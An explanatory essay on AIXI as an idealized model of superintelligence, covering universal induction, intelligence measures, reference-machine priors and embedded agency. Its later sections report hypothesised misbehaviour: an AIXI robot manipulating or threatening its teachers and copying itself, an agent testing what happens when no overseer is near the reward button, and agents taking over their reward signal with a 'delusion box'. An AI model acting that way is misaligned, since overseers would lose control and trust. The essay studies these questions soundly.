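# Is AIXI a useful idealized model of superintelligence and AGI?

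## What AIXI is and why Hutter proposed it as the standard for AI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power, learns about its surroundings from experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. The name joins "AI" to the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the probability distribution at its centre. Hutter said from the start that no computer can run AIXI exactly. He proposed it as a standard for judging programs that can be run.

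Researchers at Google DeepMind still use the idea. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter coauthored, places AIXI at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence, beyond both artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large, well-organized groups of experts at virtually everything. Researchers disagree about how much such a remote ideal helps explain machines that exist or soon will.

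### Predicting with every program at once

Hutter models an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image; the reward is a number, perhaps +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 the rest of the time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Hutter treats the environment as a computer program.

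If the agent knew which program it faced, finding the best policy would mean searching through the possible courses of action, which ordinary decision theory already covers. The hard part is that the agent does not know the program, and to address this Hutter used a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Solomonoff's problem was to guess the next symbol in a sequence, given the symbols so far. His answer was to consider every program that could have printed the sequence, give each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and let them vote on what comes next. In symbols, the probability of a sequence beginning with $x$ is

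$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. If the machine is fed random coin flips instead of a program, $\xi(x)$ is the probability that its output starts with $x$. The weights can serve as probabilities because they add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) proves this result, known as Kraft's inequality, in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*.

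These starting weights are the universal prior. Solomonoff induction updates them by eliminating each program that prints a wrong symbol, while the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The method quickly learns to predict any computable sequence, such as the binary digits of π. The predictor's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave the symbol that appeared. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that the sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 times the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Because this sum is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero. A similar bound holds for sequences that involve chance, if a program can compute the probabilities.

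### The equation

AIXI puts this predictor inside a planner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent on one line, but it is easier to follow in two steps. Call what the environment returns in cycle $i$ the percept $e_i$: an observation together with a reward $r_i$. The first step gives a weight $W$ to one complete course of events, from the first cycle to the last cycle of the agent's life, $m$:

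$$W = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The letter $q$ stands for a program that might be the environment, and $a_{1:m}$ is short for the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The condition under the sum picks out the programs which, when the reference machine $U$ runs them on those actions, produce exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each contributes its weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The second step uses $W$ to choose the action for the present cycle, $k$:

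$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W \cdot (r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

The bracket at the end holds the reward which that course of events would bring from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$.

The remaining symbols describe the planning. Each $\sum$ averages over the percepts the environment may send back. Each $\max$ selects the best action at a later step, when the agent will have seen more than it has now. The two alternate because the agent alternates between acting and observing, much as a chess program alternates its own moves with its opponent's. The $\arg\max$ selects the action $a_k$ with the best total.

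The equation needs no separate term for learning, because programs inconsistent with the first $k-1$ cycles, which have already happened, contribute nothing to the sum. It also needs no special provision for chance, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones and the sum covers them all. The designer chooses the possible actions and percepts, the reference machine and the lifetime $m$, and the equation determines everything else.

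In a toy example, an agent faces two levers, and only two programs fit what it has seen so far, one 2 bits long and the other 3 bits long. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which normalize to 2/3 and 1/3. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs, while the right lever gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one.

| Pulls remaining | Expected total, left first | Expected total, right first | AIXI's choice |
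|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | left |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | either |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 | right |

With one pull remaining, the right lever is worth only its one-in-three chance of yielding 1. With three remaining, pulling the right lever first also reveals which program is true. Two times in three it yields nothing, and the agent switches to the left lever for 0.5 on each of the last two pulls, a total of 1. One time in three it yields 1 on every pull, a total of 3. The average is 1.67, which beats the 1.5 from starting on the left. The agent explores without being told to, giving up a sure 0.5 because the equation includes the later value of the information. For the same reason, it stops experimenting once it expects no further gain. Genewein and colleagues point out that this differs from the common engineering practice of giving a learning system a bonus for novelty.

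### What the proofs cover

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent under the universal prior, because its equation selects the actions that maximize that quantity. But AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. In the lever example, if the shorter program is the true one, AIXI earns 1.0 from its three pulls, while an agent that always pulled left would earn 1.5.

No agent could avoid this kind of loss. Hutter gives the example of two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, where the reward is 1 in every later cycle, or to hell, where it is always 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. If an agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, any action it chooses would lead to hell in one of them.

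The other solid result is that AIXI inherits the convergence of Solomonoff's predictions, but only along the path it actually takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not the value of actions it passes up. An agent that always pulls the left lever can predict that lever's results perfectly and still be mistaken about the right lever forever.

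*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. The conjecture fails in general, because some choices of universal prior lead AIXI to stop exploring too soon. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones, so it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies. The summary of Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), which describes AIXI's behaviour as optimal in any computable environment, therefore overstates what has been proved.

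### Why nobody can run it

To evaluate the equation, a computer would have to find every program that reproduces the history so far. There are infinitely many candidates, and some run forever without printing the next symbol. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer can approach the sum from below by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each match, but it cannot determine how much of the sum is still missing. AIXI is therefore incomputable, which means that no program can calculate its actions exactly, however long it runs.

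Hutter described AIXI as "limit-computable", a weaker standard under which a program keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, with no signal that it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) corrected this, showing that AIXI as originally defined is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that actions can tie. With two pulls remaining, the levers above are worth exactly the same, and a program that only approximates their values may switch between them for ever. Another is that Hutter's original formula for an unending life conditions on the agent surviving for ever. A version of AIXI is limit-computable if it uses a different formula for future value and may choose any action within some small margin of the best.

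Hutter had a computable substitute, AIXI*tl*, from the beginning. It considers every program of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle. Each program must output a proposed action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain, and AIXI*tl* admits only programs for which it has found a proof that these estimates are never too high. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXI*tl* performs at least as well as any agent within the same limits of time and length, provided that agent's actions can be justified by provable reward estimates.

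Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of text, $2^l$ has 302 digits. Before the first cycle, the algorithm also searches through all proofs up to some maximum length, which Hutter expects to take far longer than the cycles themselves.

### Hutter's case

Hutter's argument for AIXI begins with chess, which becomes trivial with unlimited computation because a machine can search every line of play. Unlimited computation doesn't make driving a car or surviving in the wild trivial, because nobody has written down exactly what the problem is. Hutter uses four premises to argue that AIXI is the missing definition, first in his paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and more fully in the 2005 book.

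Hutter accepts that intelligence has many aspects, including creativity, learning, language and planning, but holds that most if not all of them amount to pursuing a goal, and that a numerical reward can express any goal. On this view, an agent is more intelligent the more reward it collects across a wide range of environments. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this definition into a formula, the Legg-Hutter score, on which AIXI gets the highest score by definition.

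The universal prior gives more weight to shorter programs. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence with Ockham's preference for the simplest. Statisticians have other ways of choosing a prior, such as treating symmetrical possibilities alike, but Hutter argues that only Ockham's razor yields one in every situation. A program's length depends on the reference machine, though Hutter considered this effect slight.

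Hutter's formal model treats the agent and its environment as two separate machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes. Each machine also has a private workspace that the other cannot access. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game.

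Hutter considers it one of his key insights that we can ask how much experience an agent needs without asking how long it must compute. Code-breaking shows that a problem can require little experience but a great deal of computation. In a public-key cipher, the published key already determines the secret one, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to read the messages, although a real computer might take longer than anyone could wait to recover the secret key. Hutter concedes that computation time matters in the real world, but he claims that AIXI has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions" and that a formal theory can be a great step forward even when nobody can compute with it.

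Anyone who accepts all four premises has little basis for rejecting AIXI as the ideal, because the equation does little more than combine them. The serious objections are therefore to the premises, which Hutter has not abandoned. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and also presents algorithms that approximate it.

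### Three senses of "useful"

If AIXI is a gold standard, engineers might be able to build better AI by approximating it more and more closely. Genewein and colleagues are cautious about this. They compare Universal AI theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern combustion engine, and they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

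The comparison with thermodynamics works better if AIXI is treated as an upper bound on intelligence. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of any heat engine, including engines nobody has designed yet, and AIXI might limit intelligence in the same way. The mathematics of the bound is secure, but how much the bound matters depends on whether expected reward under the universal prior measures what people mean by intelligence, and on whether real systems can come close enough to it.

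AIXI might also help predict what advanced AI will do. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society, and guessed that it would probably improve itself, and copy itself if copies served its goals. It might manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. It would probably not tamper with its own reward system, for roughly the reason that most people avoid hard drugs. Because AIXI is fully formal, he argued, mathematics might one day replace such guesses with definite answers about the social behaviour of superintelligent machines. Those answers would apply to a real machine only if it resembled AIXI in the respects that produce the behaviour. A proof that no agent can outscore AIXI is not evidence of that resemblance.

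## Whether AIXI's measure of intelligence holds up

The claim that AIXI is an upper bound on intelligence depends on a particular way of measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it, the Legg-Hutter score of a policy $\pi$, is

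$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so the weights follow the universal prior.

Some environments must count more than others, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by analogy with IQ tests. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is expected to answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. People who prefer the simpler rule score higher on IQ tests, and agents that do the same score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

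The score also separates good judgement from good luck. In one of their examples, a questioner points to each of twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note if the answer is yes. By round 13, a sensible player always says yes. If the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in that round, a player who failed to notice the pattern might survive, but would not be more intelligent than the sensible player.

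Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. They say humans might not score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

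AIXI gets the highest score because this weighted sum is the expected reward that AIXI's equation maximizes. Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier agent ranking that Hutter had designed around AIXI's equation. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence of its intelligence.

The formula ignores how an agent arrives at its actions. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter proved that such a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score if later rewards count for less and less. The table needs to store AIXI's actions only for enough of the early cycles, and its actions after that can be anything.

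### The weight of simple environments

Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100 bits (about 12 characters of text), yet performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score.

If a trivial game takes 20 bits to describe and a demanding task takes 1,000, an advantage of 0.01 in the game adds more to an agent's score than perfect performance in a trillion such demanding tasks. Legg and Hutter themselves noted that short programs contribute by far the most to the score.

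The 100-bit figure is an illustration, not a calculated threshold. The weights add up to at most 1, so environments whose descriptions exceed some length must count for almost nothing, but that length depends on the reference machine. Simple environments can also be hard, since a short program can generate very complicated behaviour. The objection is strongest when the score is used to compare real systems, because people care which system is better at medicine or law, and those environments need very long descriptions.

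Alexander's alternative replaces the preference for simplicity with a vote among environments. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and the votes decide which agent is more intelligent. With finitely many voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any voting method meeting certain reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many voters, methods without a dictator exist, and each corresponds to an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which groups of voters are large enough to win. Alexander can prove, for example, that under one way of combining agents into teams, a team with more intelligent members is itself more intelligent. But different ultrafilters can rank the same agents differently, and logicians have shown that nobody can write down a concrete example of the kind he needs.

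### The choice of reference machine

Hutter thought the choice of reference machine had little effect, and he had good reason to think so for prediction. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits to any program and a bounded number of errors to Solomonoff's predictions. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor among simple machines. Leike and Hutter showed that the guarantee for prediction does not extend to agents that act, by constructing two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly.

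They call one of them the indifference prior. It is defined for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles, using a reference machine on which every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one per cycle. When a cycle's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's two actions before passing its choice to the rest of the program; when the bit is 0, it passes the choice on unchanged. Every string of $m$ bits has the same weight, so for each world in which one action earns a reward in a given cycle, there is an equally weighted world in which the other action earns it. Because each cycle has its own bit, nothing the agent learns in one cycle helps it choose in the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how its designer breaks ties.

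Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than the agent's life, and the result fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, is harder to dismiss. It can make AIXI follow any policy that a program can compute, such as always pulling the left lever. Consider a world that behaves exactly as the original universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, and pays zero forever from the first departure. Give this punishing world a weight of $1/2$, and the original mixture of all environments a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent's degrees of belief are

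$$\text{punishing world: } \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.91 \qquad\qquad \text{original mixture: } \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.09$$

If AIXI departs from the policy, it expects no reward from the punishing world. It assigns the original mixture a probability of only about 9%, and the highest possible value there is 1, so departing is worth at most 0.091. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a value of more than 0.1 from doing so.

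Experience does not correct the mistake. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world and the original mixture predict the same observations and rewards, so Bayesian updating leaves the 91% unchanged. Only deviating from the policy would distinguish the two, and AIXI does not deviate. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent guesses the bits of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows that policy, although guessing at random would earn 1/2.

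Requiring the new machine and the original to run each other's programs with only a short translator would not exclude all such machines. Leike and Hutter calculated that with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator must describe the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, so it is short if all three are simple. The requirement also presupposes a good machine to compare with, and Markus Müller's earlier attempt to identify the most natural machine mathematically had failed.

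The consequences for the Legg-Hutter score are severe:

- An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.
- For any given AIXI, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Nearly all the weight goes to a heaven-or-hell world, like those in Hutter's example, where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other leads to heaven.
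- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine.

AIXI is thus the most intelligent agent only on a scale that uses AIXI's own reference machine. Pareto optimality involves no weights, but it cannot set AIXI apart because, as the previous section noted, every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. Some computable environment leads both to the first such point, then gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0 forever. No rival can therefore do at least as well in every environment.

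Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, dependent on the choice of reference machine, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard. One remedy is to make the agent explore more. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, eventually performs as well on average as the best policy could from the situations BayesExp has reached, whatever the reference machine. To do this, it must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also fall into a trap where every policy does equally badly, and it would still meet this optimality criterion because no policy could do better from there.

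### Two defences of the prior

Cole Wyeth, one of Hutter's coauthors, considers the result natural and not much of an obstacle. He argues that the choice of a reference machine encodes knowledge, because a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another, and that an agent that believes an experiment is too risky is right not to try it. In his view, AIXI can still correct its misconceptions if someone gives it suitable experience instead of leaving it to find out for itself.

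The dogmatic prior supports his last point. The punishing world gives zero probability to any reward after a departure, so a single recorded departure followed by a reward would rule it out. But a designer could construct another prior that postpones the punishment to the next departure. Wyeth's defence also has a drawback. Hutter had presented Ockham's razor as a way to choose a prior in every situation, including one where the agent knows nothing. If the reference machine encodes knowledge, somebody has to supply it, and the quality of that knowledge limits how well AIXI can perform.

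Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept this and build on it. They begin with the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no learner can do better than chance without some prior bias. Suppose an unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and we have seen it map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible values. Past success with simple rules does not by itself justify favoring them in new problems, because inferring what new problems will be like from old ones is itself a learning problem that requires a prior bias.

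They propose measuring simplicity relative to the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. Formally, they give the reference machine an extra tape that holds this information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a learner that has a copy can refer to it in a few words, so it is simple for that learner. The choice of language then matters much less, because the tape includes every programming language available to the learner.

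Ebtekar and colleagues' main theorem compares Solomonoff induction, equipped with this tape, to any rival predictor. At every step, each predictor's penalty is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what happened. The rival's total penalty can be lower than Solomonoff induction's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and Solomonoff induction lacked, plus a constant. They also prove that no short program can create such information, so nobody can invent a better predictor without in effect already knowing some of the data.

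This is a good answer to the charge that the prior is arbitrary, but the theorem covers only prediction, not action. An agent with the dogmatic prior can predict almost perfectly and still never try the better lever. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this prior gives every history that follows the policy 0.55 times the probability that the original prior gives it. By the theorem's measure, the change adds less than one bit of prediction error over the agent's whole life.

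### Goertzel's alternative

A designer could choose the weights openly, as Ben Goertzel did in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). Goertzel, who helped organize AGI as a research field in the 2000s, started from the Legg-Hutter score but wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are somewhat general but also specialized for particular environments and goals. Intelligence in this sense means using limited resources to do well at the tasks that matter.

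He offered two definitions, which he restated in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). An agent's pragmatic general intelligence is its expected performance when both the environment and the goal are drawn from chosen probability distributions:

$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g)\,V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$$

The distribution $\nu$ gives the weight of each environment $\mu$, $\gamma$ gives the weight of each goal $g$, and $V_{\mu,g}^{\pi}$ measures how well the agent achieves that goal in that environment over a suitable length of time. For a household robot, the weights could favour kitchens and cooking over the 20-bit games that dominate the Legg-Hutter score. Efficient pragmatic general intelligence also adjusts performance for the computation the agent uses on each goal.

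Under the first definition, if the agent has unlimited computation and receives its goals as rewards, the best possible agent is still a Bayesian planner built like AIXI, with Goertzel's distributions in place of the universal prior. The efficiency version is a larger change because it penalizes AIXI for its unlimited computation.

Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. When another researcher proposed testing agents only on problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, they replied that an agent able to solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent. This is a fair point about the upper bound, since the concept should not depend on what today's computers can do. It is much less convincing when comparing existing machines, because a system that takes a thousand years to answer a question is useless to anyone who needs the answer soon.

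Dividing reward by computation can rank the least successful agent first. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 using 1,000 units of computation, another earns 0.6 using 10, and a third earns 0.1 using one. Their scores are 0.0009, 0.06 and 0.1, so the third agent ranks highest. Anyone using the definition must decide how to weigh performance against computation, as well as which environments and goals count. Deep Blue would score extremely well if all the weight were on chess, so Goertzel added a separate measure of how general a system is to distinguish such cases. His definitions still require the choices that Leike and Hutter found hidden in the reference machine, but they make those choices explicit so that people can debate them.

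### From the score to definitions of AGI and ASI

Legg's later work defines AI progress by comparison with people. *Levels of AGI* (2023), which he wrote with Meredith Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes five levels. A system that matches the median person is "Competent AGI", and one at the top level outperforms individual experts.

In the 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, define AGI by the competent level but set a much higher bar for ASI. An ASI must outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who have ten years to spend on a single problem, and it must be perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem.

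The report calls its use of the Legg-Hutter score "not literal". It uses the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending well beyond the human level, so the exact thresholds matter less than the distance between them. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialized algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to overtake that algorithm only as the set widens towards all computable tasks, and only if AIXI learns from the same data. They also consider counting only tasks of present or future interest to humans, but strictly limiting the tasks this way would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

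In 2007 Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, and they criticized the use of human IQ tests on machines as anthropocentric. The 2026 thresholds are defined relative to humans. Because people become more capable as their tools improve, the report has to specify which people it means and which year's technology they have. An absolute scale would avoid this problem.

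## Whether an agent outside its world can model one inside it

AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score both assume Cartesian separation, in which the agent sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. A real AI system runs on a computer that draws power from the world and that a flood could destroy.

AIXI considers every environment that a program can compute. AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses would leave out any world that contained a machine running AIXI. The computable substitute AIXI*tl* has the same gap because it needs far more computation than any program it considers. Both agents also plan as if their rules will always choose their later actions. Each hypothesis takes those actions as input and contains no mechanism that produces them.

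*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes what AIXI leaves out by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. Emmy is an embedded agent, with no fixed channel through which all her inputs and outputs pass. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can think about herself and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and those parts can fail or work against each other.

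Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theorist can learn from a model that, like AIXI, requires too much computation to run. They also point out that AIXI's predictions stay close to those of the best computable predictor even if the world is not computable. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be among its hypotheses, so nobody knows how well it would act in a world that contains it.

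Adding the agent to its own model creates a new difficulty, because an agent that can predict itself knows it will take only one of its possible actions. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that knows its own source code must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what it would get in each case, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money. Otherwise it takes the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Proving that statement would lead the agent to take the $5, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, this circularity is enough to make the statement provable, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. AIXI avoids this problem only because its model doesn't predict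 its own choice.

### The anvil problem

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Bensinger (2014) developed the argument in a dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*. Even if the machine had sensors that scanned its own transistors, and could predict their readings perfectly, Bensinger argues that it would still assume its future choices come from the AIXI equation, so it would not expect damage to the transistors to change those choices.

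*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI can represent its own death, which stronger versions of the argument deny. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts. In such an environment, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death. If they add up to 0.9, there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent never observes or does anything again. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximizes reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

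Whether the agent avoids death then depends on the scale of its rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment tries to stay alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, death becomes the best possible outcome and the same agent seeks it. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's behaviour, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values shift.

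Experience also makes AIXI increasingly confident that it will survive. Suppose an agent starts by assigning equal probability to a safe world and a world with a 10% risk of death in each cycle. After surviving 20 cycles, it assigns the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows shrinks towards zero whatever the true risk is. It may still expect death from actions it has avoided.

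Being able to represent death does not tell the agent that an anvil would cause it. Hutter's suggestion was to teach the agent with a reward button, for example by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger raises three difficulties:

- The agent learns which actions its programmers consider dangerous, and they may not recognize an unfamiliar threat.
- Small punishments near the edge of a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, which might be worth a look.
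- The agent can notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button, and then test what happens when nobody is there.

Wyeth's reply relies on prediction instead of punishment. AIXI's equation does not specify what the agent should conclude when its history contains an action it would not have chosen. The agent could accept the action and continue as if someone else had chosen it, but then it would learn nothing about its own hardware. Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what AIXI would have done in every earlier cycle. If a camera shows the robot's arm doing something else, the agent has to explain the mismatch as a fact about its environment.

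Engineers could therefore tamper harmlessly with the computer while the agent observes that its arm doesn't move as it chose. The simplest programs that fit this experience would link the state of the circuits to whether the agent controls the arm. They would also imply that crushing the circuits ends that control permanently, perhaps with zero reward from then on. Wyeth proved that when a computable process interferes with this agent's actions, the agent gets as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules included the interference. The agent still cannot believe that the computer produces its choices, but it has a reason to protect the computer.

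The reply depends on the agent having experiences it can survive. Somebody has to provide them before the agent is able to destroy itself, and the agent has to apply what it learns to dangers that nobody rehearsed. This is reasonable to expect of a very good predictor, and children depend on pain and on their parents in a similar way. An approximation's behavior is harder to predict. It makes mistakes that AIXI would not, so it might take its own earlier errors for outside interference. Wyeth has not been able to prove how an approximation would respond.

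### A partner who reads the code

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, designed a game in which understanding the world is not enough to win. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and meets Omega, whose cargo is worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight memory registers of Rob's computer contain a simple program that is certain to hand over the $1 cargo. Omega checks those registers directly because it lacks the computing power to simulate Rob.

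A short program written for the game wins the $100, but AIXI*tl* never does, however large it is and however often it plays, because it can change only its output register. Hutter's guarantee that AIXI*tl* does at least as well as other agents within the same limits therefore fails when the agent is inside the world and others can inspect it.

Soares designed the game to make the failure clear, and he also offered a second, more realistic one. Rob and Omega each get 2 points if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 and leave Omega with nothing by finding an exploit, but the search takes so much computation that it heats up his computer. Omega can measure the heat and defect, in which case both get 1. Rob therefore does best by limiting his computation. AIXI*tl* cannot choose to do this, because it runs through its enormous list of programs in every cycle.

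Wyeth answers that such situations almost never occur. He compares the trade to dealing with a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people could not produce the pattern either, except by directing their attention to certain kinds of thought. He suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability by having an inner agent choose which computations an outer layer performs.

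Soares acknowledges that someone could also connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its own program, but the result would no longer be AIXI*tl* and would lose its guarantees. Wyeth is probably right that these cases are rare for humans. They could be more common for software, since programs are much easier to copy and inspect than brains.

### Taking over the reward

Wireheading means gaining reward by taking over the reward or observation signal instead of doing the intended task. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied it with an imaginary "delusion box", which the agent can program to change its observations before it receives them. They considered four agents built like AIXI, each with a different aim.

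| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (AIXI's type) | Its reward signal | Yes | It can fix the signal at the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes | It can forge the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
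| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it rules out | Not consistently | Forged observations reveal nothing new about the world |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it starts using the box at the latest when

$$P(\text{box}) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

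With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is a probability of two-thirds.

Hutter's comparison of AIXI to people who avoid hard drugs is therefore weaker than it looks. Drugs can ruin a person's health and judgement, but this agent can overwrite its reward without changing its other observations, so it still reasons as well as before.

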